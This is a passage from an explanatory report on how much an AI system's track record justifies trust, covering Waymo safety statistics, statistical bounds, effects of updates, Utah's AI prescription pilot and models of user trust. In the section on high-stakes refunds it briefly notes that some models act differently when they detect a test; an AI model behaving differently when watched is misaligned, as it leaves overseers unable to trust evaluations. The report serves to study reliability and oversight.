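The averages also combine very different results for different cities and types of crash. For all police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent below it in San Francisco and 3 per cent above it in Austin, where the result is based on only two crashes. By Waymo's own count, its cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear collisions. A robotaxi has limited control over the driver behind it, and in the IIHS sample the Waymo was the car in front in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle front-to-rear collisions.

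Nobody died in the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says pooled safety figures can be used as public relations and to play down rare situations, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Others object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking. Waymo responds with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles,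 carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models. This answers much of the objection about old cars, though Waymo took part in the study. The study doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober and attentive driver.

About half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, which also lowers the injury figures because there were fewer people to hurt. According to Quartz (2026), analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance, so the record is limited to those roads. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey described the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That seems about right for the places and years the study covers.

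### When old successes stop counting

The 3/n bound assumes that the system stays the same, future tasks resemble past ones, the trials are independent and somebody notices every failure. Several of these assumptions caused problems for Waymo in November 2026.

Waymo's safety figures leave out freeways because its cars had driven so few miles on them. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said these events caused no collisions or injuries. Still, the cars' hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had provided very little evidence of how they would handle a closed freeway lane.

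An ordinary user can make the same mistake with a much smaller record. Suppose 270 of someone's 300 clean outputs came from routine tasks and 30 from hard ones. The 1 per cent bound holds for that mix, but not if the work shifts towards hard tasks, because the bound for those alone is about 10 per cent. More elaborate guarantees have the same weakness. At the National Academies workshop, Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania described conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers guaranteed to include the right one, say, 95 per cent of the time. That guarantee is an average, so the method could be wrong every time for a group that makes up less than 5 per cent of the population. The guarantee also no longer holds if new data stop resembling the old.

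The mix of tasks can change without anyone deciding it should. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, warn that a military AI system that was ready when it entered service can become "un-ready" as its performance drifts. Similarly, if several suppliers adopted a new invoice layout, a program that reads invoices could start to confuse the tax with the total, even though nobody had changed the software. It would still produce neat columns of figures, so nothing would look wrong.

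A user who checks only a sample will find such drift late. If the user checks one output in ten at random, they will miss nine errors on average before catching the first. A higher failure rate makes the errors arrive sooner but doesn't change that average. Software can also compare incoming data with the old data and raise an alarm when they look different, but this detects only a change in the inputs, not whether the answers are still right. The National Academies committee wants Air Force platforms to record both the inputs and any unexpected behaviour, so that engineers can retrain a model and test it on the old conditions as well as the new. It found that the units that would operate these systems had neither the staff nor the equipment to monitor or retrain them.

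The easiest assumption to overlook is that the trials are independent, and it determines how many trials there really are. Suppose a tester takes ten problems and writes 30 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. If the system always gets all versions of a problem right or all of them wrong, the tester has ten trials, not 300, and the upper bound on its failure rate after a perfect score is 26 per cent. A fleet of cars has this problem too. Thousands of cars will meet a rare situation sooner than one car would, but if they run the same software, they may all mishandle it the same way. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's recalls over closed freeway lanes and police officers' hand signals covered all 4,488 of its vehicles.

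If people notice only a fraction d of failures, a record of n trials with no noticed failures puts an upper bound of about 3/(dn) on the failure rate. With 300 trials and a checker who catches a fifth of the errors, the bound is 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Unnoticed failures also make human drivers look safer than they are. Police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, according to a federal estimate that Waymo cites. Waymo's cars may look safer than they are for a different reason, because a crash record omits dangerous acts that don't end in a crash. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars around its school buses, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

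Waymo responded with a software fix in late 2025. A year later, the federal road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix had worked, since most of the violations had happened after Waymo said every car had it. The Straits Times also reports Waymo's statement that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. We can't calculate the 3/n bound for those eight months without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, and schools were closed for part of that time.

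### What an update does to the record

A fix is also a change to the system, and after a change nobody knows how much of the old record still applies. One approach is to give the old trials less weight. If a user with 300 clean trials gives each one a weight of 0.2 after an update, the record counts as 60 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent, and the expected failure rate rises from 0.33 to 1.6 per cent. It would take 240 clean trials of the new version to bring the upper bound back to 1 per cent.

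The weight is a matter of judgement. It makes more sense to ask how the update might have gone wrong. Suppose a user thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the update left this task alone and a 5 per cent chance that it broke something, so that the system now fails one time in ten. The expected failure rate rises from 0.33 to 0.8 per cent. Thirty trials without a failure are then enough to bring it back to 0.33 per cent, because a system that fails one time in ten would rarely get through thirty tasks. A short retest is therefore a good way to catch a serious break, but it would often miss a small decline. A system whose failure rate had risen from 0.33 to 1 per cent would pass the same thirty trials about three times in four.

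Waymo's figures pool all its software releases. The company argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group, and that recent releases account for most of the miles anyway because the fleet has grown so much. The pooled figures are reasonable evidence about the service as a whole over those years, but weaker evidence about the version on the road today. Waymo relies on separate tests and a safety case to decide whether each new release is ready.

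A more accurate version of a system can also worsen the results its user gets. Suppose a system is right on 80 cases out of 100, and the user has learned to recognise the kind of case it gets wrong and handles those 20 by hand. If the user makes no mistakes, the two together get all 100 right. An update then raises the system's accuracy to 90 per cent: it now gets the 20 difficult cases right but fails on ten that it used to get right. The user goes on doing the 20 by hand and accepting the system's answers on the other 80, so ten errors get through and the team's accuracy falls from 100 to 90 per cent.

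Bansal and colleagues found this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Participants in an online task repeatedly decided whether to accept an AI's recommendation, and learned from the results in which cases it tended to be wrong. A more accurate update could lower the team's performance if it introduced errors in cases where people had come to rely on the AI. The researchers measured an update's *compatibility* as the share of the old version's correct recommendations that the new version keeps, which is 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent, in the invented example. They then retrained models in the ordinary way on data about criminal reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, and the updates often had poor compatibility. Developers can improve compatibility by penalising new errors more heavily during training, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

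Language models have the same problem. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84 to 51 per cent, which is close to chance, while the older GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put extra formatting marks around its code. These marks hardly matter to a person reading the code, but they would break software that runs it automatically. Developers can reduce such losses. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that removed up to 40 per cent of the cases that a newer version of Meta's Llama model got wrong after an older version had got them right.

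A track record can become invalid even when the model stays the same. Suppose a company tries one model on the same 100 long tasks with two sets of surrounding software. The first gives the model only the latest message, and the model gets 60 tasks right. The second also gives it notes on the earlier steps, and it gets 95 right. Both scores depend on the software as well as the model, so a customer needs the score from the setup most like their own. A track record therefore applies to the whole configuration, which consists of the model, its instructions, its tools, its memory and the software that connects them. A company that replaces any of these has updated the system, even if the developer hasn't released a new model.

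### Retesting after a change

Nobody can run 6,000 trials after every update, so institutions need a rule for how much testing to repeat. The National Academies committee proposes matching the retest to the size of the change. It expects that later versions will usually need less testing than earlier ones, based on experience with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse imagery. If lives or missions depend on a system, any substantive update must at least go through an operational test before it enters service. The test can be small and can use a realistic simulation, and the committee wants people who tested the original version to take part. Testers, developers and users should all know how much testing each update needs.

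It is hard to tell how big a change is. Engineers can often see which parts of conventional software an edit could affect, but retraining a neural network may alter its behaviour on tasks that nobody meant to touch. GPT-4's formatting marks show that even a change that looks trivial can break software that relies on the model's output. It would be safer to judge the size of a change by its effects, running the old and new versions on the same tasks and counting the answers that differ. Testers can then look first at those answers.

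The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. When it first applies for permission to sell the device, the manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan, an option Congress wrote into law in December 2022. In its final guidance of December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of each planned change, a protocol for collecting data, retraining and testing, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release an update without filing a new application, provided the update stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests. An update that goes beyond the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

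Fixing the tests and the pass mark beforehand makes it much harder for a developer to pick tasks on which the new version does well, or to decide that a disappointing result was within the expected range. However, the plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. A manufacturer can plan to retrain a scan-reading program on images from new hospitals, but it can't easily plan to fix a flaw that nobody has discovered yet, which is when it most needs an update. The committee's approach works better for unforeseen changes because testers can look at any change once it exists, though it relies more on their judgement and independence.

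The two approaches would work well together, with agreed tests for routine updates and a fresh assessment for everything else. Both require someone to know that the system has changed. A hospital that builds a tool on another company's language model can't promise the FDA how that model will change, and may not notice a change until the answers look different. It could pay for access to a fixed version, or run a few dozen standard questions with known answers every morning. Thirty questions a day would quickly expose a serious failure, but would do much less to show that a system that used to be right 99.95 per cent of the time still is.

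## Does success on low-risk tasks justify confidence in high-risk ones?

Most organisations first try a new AI system where its mistakes do little harm. A shop might let an assistant decide on $50 refunds and, after 1,000 requests without a mistake, consider letting it decide on $5,000 refunds. The National Academies committee expects users to think this way, writing that continued high performance in lower-risk tasks "will give users more confidence" when they face higher-risk ones.

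This prediction about users is probably right, but it doesn't settle whether their confidence should rise. The committee wants much more rigorous testing for safety-critical and mission-critical systems than for others, so it presumably wouldn't accept a good record on low-risk tasks as enough.

Even if large refunds were as easy as small ones, the shop's record would be too short to justify skipping the check on a $5,000 refund. By the rule of three, 1,000 requests without a mistake put an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate. If a check costs $5 and a mistake costs the whole refund, skipping the check makes sense only if the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, which would take 3,000 such requests to show.

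### What has to stay the same

The assistant's performance on small refunds is evidence about how it will handle large ones only if the same things cause mistakes in both. If it tends to misread dates on receipts, small refunds will reveal this as well as large ones would. But if most large refunds go to business customers with contracts, the assistant may also misread a contract, and small refunds without contracts can't show whether it does.

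The requests also have to be similar in content and difficulty. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes small neural networks trained on an artificial prediction task with known correct probabilities. On ordinary inputs, the networks' average error was less than a thirtieth of the limit the researchers had set, but on specially constructed inputs, the predicted probabilities were wrong by up to about 25 percentage points. Language models are far larger, so this shows only that a system can have a nearly perfect record on ordinary cases and still fail badly on unusual ones.

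The assistant's permissions and tools matter too. Suppose it pays small refunds as store credit, which staff can cancel, but needs access to the bank account to pay large ones. With that access, it could send money to the wrong account, which it couldn't do before. Its configuration has changed, so its record on small refunds no longer fully applies.

Higher stakes can also change how people and the system behave. Some models act differently when they detect a test, and a model might also treat a request differently because it looks important. A fraudster with little reason to study the assistant for $50 might spend a week on it for $5,000. Because fraudsters choose what to send, a weakness that affects one ordinary request in 10,000 could affect every request from someone who has found it.

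### Counting the cases that are relevant

Suppose only 50 of the shop's 1,000 small requests involved a business customer with a contract. The shop then has 50 relevant trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate for large refunds is about 6 per cent, not 0.3 per cent. The bound may be higher, because customers who wrongly lose $50 don't always complain. If the staff hear about only half the mistakes, it is about 12 per cent.

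The other 950 requests are still evidence about contract requests if both kinds might fail for the same reasons. Suppose the manager, after seeing the record, is 80 per cent sure that both kinds have the same failure rate. If they do, all 1,000 trials count, and the expected failure rate with a uniform prior is 0.1 per cent. If they don't, only the 50 contract requests count, and the expected rate is 1.9 per cent. The weighted average is 0.46 per cent.

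Another 1,000 clean ordinary requests would lower that average only to 0.42 per cent. Another 50 clean contract requests would lower it to 0.20 per cent, partly because they would also make the manager more confident that the two kinds of request are alike. A few relevant trials can therefore be more informative than many easy ones.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds the same pattern for self-driving cars, using a cautious method that assumes the worst prior compatible with the assessor's stated beliefs. With 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting, confidence in the car is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9 per cent, and more of these add very little. This is a favourable case, because 9 per cent of scenarios in the new setting are adverse, compared with 14 per cent in the old one. A shop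 that moves from small refunds to large ones will probably face a larger share of adverse cases, so its old record should help it less.

### How people generalise from a model's answers

Few users do such calculations. They see some answers and form an impression of what else the system can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these impressions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked for their estimate again. They collected 18,972 such examples across 79 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to law.

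For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's expectations about the other, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to change them. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people's expectations would change. Given one pair that changed expectations and one that didn't, BERT would pick the pair that did about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a method that used only whether the first answer was correct. People's generalisations therefore follow patterns, but the patterns can mislead them. People who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident about a basic arithmetic question, yet Meta's Llama-2 70B got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong.

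A more capable model can therefore produce worse results. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might give the first model only arithmetic and receive only correct answers. If the user concludes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

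Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well their right and wrong answers matched people's expectations. When right and wrong answers had equal weight, which suits a user who relies on a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and the much smaller Alpaca 7B lowest (0.466). When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, which suits a user who wants to be 99 per cent sure, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca highest (0.392). They concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

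This result is poor evidence that careful users would come to more harm with GPT-4 than with Alpaca. The difference is only 0.013, and the comparison uses BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score mostly measures how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that people's average confidence on those questions was roughly 60 per cent for both models, and a user who insisted on 99 per cent confidence wouldn't normally rely on such an answer. GPT-4 also makes fewer mistakes. The result is still good evidence that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's.

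Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with newer models. The participants also saw only one answer before they updated their beliefs, whereas real users see many. But Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people can keep making a similar mistake even after a lot of experience. They gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems, and it did no worse on those people found hard. Their participants still expected it to do worse on them, as a person would.

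In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI was right 66 per cent of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right 78 per cent of the time on the easy ones and 23 per cent on the hard ones. So the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34 per cent of participants ended up giving it both kinds, compared with 15 per cent when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

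The researchers chose these success rates to make over-adoption likely, and each group had fewer than 60 people, so the percentages won't apply everywhere. But the mistake matters for high-risk work because high-risk tasks aren't always hard. Copying a dose or an account number is easy for a person, and a user who has watched an assistant solve difficult problems may not think to check that it copied the number correctly.

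People can also make the opposite mistake and lose too much confidence in an AI after seeing it fail. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents answers that were equally useless but differed in how strange they seemed. Most of the chatbot's answers were good, but only 39 per cent of the parents who saw the strange ones chose a link to it afterwards, compared with 49 per cent of the others. People may be worse at predicting AI than at predicting each other. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's.

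### Newer models are still uneven

These experiments used old models, but newer ones are uneven too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls leading systems "jagged" because they excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 85 visual puzzles that require repeated looking, such as tracing a rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 per cent, with zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of puzzle, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding, scored 3.5 per cent. Agents that could write their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7 and 50.6 per cent, but often didn't detect when those programs failed.

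The researchers designed the puzzles to expose this weakness, so the scores don't represent visual work in general. They do show that a user couldn't have inferred a model's ability to follow a rope, or perhaps a wire in a photograph, from its ability to write software. Later models may do better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) advises repeating failed tests when a new model comes out. It also cites an experiment in which 758 consultants did much better with a model's help on tasks the model could handle, but worse on a similarly difficult task that it couldn't.

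Better models may not remove this unevenness. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with pylons, where the long spans between pylons are unsafe. If half the spans are two metres long and half are eight, the average span is five metres. But 80 per cent of the bridge's length is made up of long spans, so the average span experienced by someone crossing it is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but the longer ones still make up 80 per cent of the crossing. Gans's model is purely theoretical, but it explains how a user can meet more trouble than a benchmark average suggests, and why knowing where the gaps are can be as useful as having fewer of them.

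### Widening use in steps

One way to find the gaps is to expand a system's use gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this works in aviation. A type of airliner may make over 100 million flights in its lifetime but only about 1,000 test flights before approval. Those tests can't justify confidence in the whole lifetime, but regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are in service. Flights in that period provide evidence for the next, when the fleet is larger. For self-driving cars, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar method that ties each stage to a cautious estimate of the chance of completing it without a failure.

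Expanding a system's use in small steps doesn't make a failure less likely. With a uniform prior, a system with 250 uses without a failure has about a 1 per cent chance of reaching 25,000 without one, whether it gets there in one step or fifty. The benefit of small steps is that fewer uses go wrong before someone stops the system. Engineers can be more confident in airliners because they can argue from the way they built the software that it may contain no dangerous fault. If there is a 90 per cent chance that it contains none, the chance of a lifetime without a failure is at least 90 per cent, however many flights there are. NVIDIA's vehicle-safety team told the National Academies committee that AI will always have some way of failing, so engineers can't make that argument for a neural network.

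In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions. The law doesn't normally allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot began with 190 common medicines and excluded pain medicines, ADHD medicines and injections. Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the system renews that class by itself, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Counting each class separately is sensible, because success with one class may be weak evidence of success with another.

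TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9 per cent. So out of every 1,000 requests, the system would have renewed about 65 that a doctor would have looked into further. Many of those renewals may have been harmless. Before the pilot, Doctronic told regulators that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases. That result came from a different task and a different measure, so it could not replace a review of actual renewals.

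The review still can't rule out rare, severe failures. If the system makes a dangerous error once in 5,000 renewals, 250 reviews have a 95 per cent chance of containing none. Over 50,000 renewals, it would make about ten. The doctors also rely on information the AI has gathered, so they may miss a symptom it never asked about. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal. A clinician would consider whether the medicine had caused it.

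Patients may also behave differently once the doctors stop reviewing. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports concerns that people with addictions could manipulate the system, though excluding commonly abused medicines reduces that risk. The review stage can't fully test for this, because patients have less reason to try to fool the system while a doctor reads every recommendation.

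The reported rule specifies how many prescriptions move a class forward, but not how many errors would move it back. A plan for stepwise use needs both. For the shop's large refunds, it might look like this:

| What the assistant does | What the step tests | When to step back | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a decision, and staff decide | Accuracy on real large requests | It suggests paying a fraudulent claim | What fraudsters try once staff stop deciding |
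| Decides, and staff approve each payment | Use of the payment tool | It prepares a payment to the wrong account | Errors that staff can't recognise |
| Pays up to ten refunds a day, and staff check one in five | Performance with little supervision | One serious error, or a change to the model or its tools | Failures too rare to appear in the trials |

### When nothing goes wrong

A long run without trouble can also make people less careful than the evidence warrants. Suppose staff check every decision at first, and after each 500 uses without a serious error their manager halves the share they check. After 2,000 uses, they check only about 6 per cent. But a system that makes a serious error once in 5,000 uses on average has a 67 per cent chance of completing 2,000 uses without one. If the manager initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the system had this error rate, and that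 it would otherwise make no serious errors, the clean record should reduce that chance only to about 7 per cent.

Something similar can happen to the rules for a system. Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep" in Utah, according to TechTarget: once people have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to make significant changes with less scrutiny than at the start. Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April, and the state's AI office replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. By October, the experiment included pilots by three more companies, and two health systems had signed on, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. This growth doesn't prove that standards have fallen, but each new company, medicine or hospital needs its own evidence, and Doctronic's record can supply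 only part of it.

Using any system requires some extrapolation, since no future case is identical to a past one. Delay can also do harm, for example when patients go without medicine because they can't get a renewal. The National Academies committee recommends a cautious version of "field to learn", in which users receive a system after rigorous initial tests and their experience helps to improve it. One speaker told the committee that a system might perform so well that leaders would have to consider using it even if they didn't fully trust it.

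Organisations can also reduce how far they need to extrapolate. A system can work on high-risk cases at little risk if it only makes suggestions and people decide, as in the first row of the table. The shop would learn more about large refunds from fifty handled this way than from another thousand small ones. It still wouldn't learn what happens when the assistant controls the money and fraudsters know it, so at first the assistant should make only a few payments alone, small enough that the shop can afford to lose them.

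## How does users' confidence change with experience?

People who work with a system form their opinion of it gradually, as they see each outcome. Psychologists have studied this since at least 1992, when John Lee and Neville Moray published a study of people running a simulated plant whose equipment sometimes failed. Their model calculated a person's trust from the level of trust a moment earlier, how well the work was going, and whether the automation had failed. In a second study, in 1994, operators tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability to run the plant by hand.

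Most later researchers measured trust only once, usually with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, point out that two people may give the same rating even though one has just lost faith in the system and the other is starting to like it.

### Updating trust after every outcome

Guo and Yang's model keeps a running total of a person's good experiences with a system, α, and another of the bad ones, β. Trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

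trust = α/(α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The starting totals represent what the person thought of the system before using it. (Formally, α and β define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each level of trust is, and the formula gives its mean.)

Suppose a user starts with α = 10 and β = 5, and adds 1 to α for each success and 3 to β for each failure. Trust, α/(α + β), begins at 10/15, or 0.67. From there, one success would raise it to 11/16, or 0.69, and one failure would lower it to 10/18, or 0.56. After that failure, the user needs six successes to get back to 0.67.

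Failures would move this user's trust further than successes even if both had the same weight. If each counted as 1, a failure would lower trust by 0.042 and a success would raise it by 0.021, because someone who already expects success learns less from seeing it. With equal weights, the model is the ordinary Bayesian rule for learning from a track record, under which one failure can rationally cancel out many successes. So trust that falls faster than it rises doesn't prove that people overreact, and researchers have to estimate the weights to find out whether they do.

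Experience also makes trust harder to move. This table follows the same user, with weights of 1 and 3, through work with a system that is right 90 per cent of the time:

| Experience so far | Trust | After one more success | After one more failure | Successes needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.688 | 0.556 | 6 |
| 100 tasks, 10 failures | 0.741 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 9 |
| 1,000 tasks, 100 failures | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.747 | 9 |

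After a thousand tasks, a failure barely changes the user's trust, although it still takes nine successes to undo. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time delivers nine successes for every failure, so the gains and losses balance and trust settles at about 0.75. If r is the system's reliability, and a success and a failure have weights s and f, trust settles at

rs/(rs + (1 − r)f)

With equal weights, this is r, so a user's trust settles at the system's reliability. With weights of 1 and 3, trust settles at 0.75 when the system is right 90 per cent of the time and at 0.44 when it is right 70 per cent of the time. More experience won't close these gaps between trust and reliability. A trust rating isn't a probability, so 0.44 needn't mean that the user expects more failures than successes. But a user who relied on systems only while trust was above 0.5 would eventually stop relying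 on one that was right 70 per cent of the time.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people with an average age of 24. Each completed 100 trials in about an hour, steering four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images. They could see the display for only one task at a time, so they had reason to rely on the drones' automatic threat alerts, which were right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. They rated their trust after every trial, and most gave failures more weight than successes.

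The model's predictions differed from people's trust ratings by 0.072 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for Optimo, a 2015 model. Those errors are larger than the first model's by a medium-to-large amount (0.63 standard deviations) and a large amount (0.91). The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Guo and Yang removed everything from the other two models except the drones' record of successes and failures. Their own model also received a new trust rating every ten trials, which kept its errors from building up. With a rating only every 25 trials, its average error rose to 0.085.

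Participants differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Guo and Yang sorted them into three groups. Most were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust moved with the drones' performance and then settled. The trust of "oscillators" kept rising and falling. "Disbelievers" reported very low trust, and four people almost never reported anything else, however the drones performed. The grouping depended partly on how well the model predicted each person's trust, so an "oscillator" may just be someone whose reasons the model doesn't capture. A manager who looks only at a team's average trust would still miss these differences, and disbelievers would probably need something other than more successes to raise their trust.

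### When failures come early or late

In Guo and Yang's model, a given user's final trust depends only on the number of successes and failures, not their order. Suppose a user attempts 100 tasks and 20 fail. If the failures all come first, trust drops to 0.13 and then climbs to 0.58. If they all come last, trust rises to 0.95 and then drops to the same 0.58.

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) treat trust as a product of ordinary memory in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*. In their model, a person deciding whether to use a system recalls similar occasions, and recent and frequent experiences come to mind most easily. The person then relies on the system if they expect a better result from it than from the alternatives, such as working by hand.

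A simplified version shows how much the order could matter. Suppose an outcome from t tasks ago counts in proportion to 1/√t, so that one from a hundred tasks ago has a tenth of the weight of the latest. If a system fails 20 of 100 tasks, its actual record is 80 per cent, but the user would expect it to be right 89 per cent of the time if the failures all came at the start and 59 per cent if they all came at the end.

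Neither way of counting is always right. If an update fixed whatever caused the early failures, the user should mostly disregard them. If the early failures were only bad luck, they are as informative as later ones. A user who doesn't know whether the system has changed can't tell which case applies.

Lebiere and colleagues built their model from an experiment in which people searched aerial images for a target. Before each search, participants chose between an automated assistant's hint, which came at once but was right only 70 per cent of the time, and a human commander's, which took five seconds but was always right. The model made similar choices, and its internal estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to people's own ratings. The model therefore doesn't need a special mechanism for trust, although this is only one task and other models might fit the data too.

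Early failures can also have a lasting effect by leading people to stop using a system. If the user who starts at 0.67 uses a system only while trust is above 0.5, failures in the first two tasks will bring trust down to 0.48 and the user will stop. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, this will happen to one user in a hundred, who will never see the successes that would have restored their trust. Had the same two failures come after five successes, trust would have fallen only to 0.58 and the user would have carried on. Participants in the drone experiment saw the results throughout, so that experiment couldn't reveal this effect.

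Users also hear about a system from each other. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams of people and robots. When a colleague reports more trust in a robot than the user has, the user's α rises by the difference, multiplied by a fixed coefficient and by the user's trust in that colleague. If the coefficient is 10, the difference is 0.2 and the user trusts the colleague at 0.5, the report adds 1 to α, the same amount as a success with a weight of 1. The model assumes that colleagues report their trust truthfully. Even truthful reports can mislead, because five colleagues who watched the same successful demonstration would give the user five reports about one event.

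### Reports that don't change

People often report the same confidence after an outcome as before it, whereas in these models they revise it every time. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with AI help on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 30 trials, participants saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, and found out whether it was right. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they thought the AI was to be right in future. Across the 7,200 trials, 67 per cent of the ratings didn't change, and 76 per cent changed by less than five points or not at all.

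On average, the ratings moved about half as far as a Bayesian rule would have moved them (a slope of 0.49, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.41 to 0.59). An earlier analysis of the same data had concluded that people learn too cautiously. Biswas and colleagues show that this average combines many ratings that did not change with a few that changed a lot. Among the ratings that did change, the slope was 0.95. Selecting only those ratings leaves out the smallest revisions, so the higher slope doesn't mean that people update almost perfectly once they decide to update.

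A user's confidence can change even when their rating doesn't. Suppose someone is 70 per cent confident in an AI, and gives that opinion as much weight as ten trials. A success should raise their confidence to 72.7 per cent, and a failure should lower it to 63.6 per cent. If they round to the nearest ten, they will report 70 after the success and 60 after the failure, so the researcher will see a change only after the failure. Once the researchers had allowed for how surprising each outcome was, they found that ratings changed slightly more often after the AI was wrong. Rounding is one possible explanation.

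Still, rounding is probably only part of the explanation. Some participants never changed a rating in 30 trials, even though the outcomes contradicted their beliefs as much as anyone else's. At the start of a task, their ratings and other participants' were both about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy. By the end, the others had narrowed that gap to 21 points, while theirs was still 30.

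None of participants' knowledge of AI, enjoyment of hard thinking or general tendency to trust automation separately predicted whose ratings would stay flat across a task. The outcome mattered more, and people were more likely to change their rating when a result was further from what they expected. Ratings also changed slightly more often in the first three trials of a task, about 37 per cent of the time, than in later ones. So if a quarterly survey finds steady confidence, the staff may have learned all they need, be rounding their ratings, or not be paying attention.

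### What users of a coding agent do

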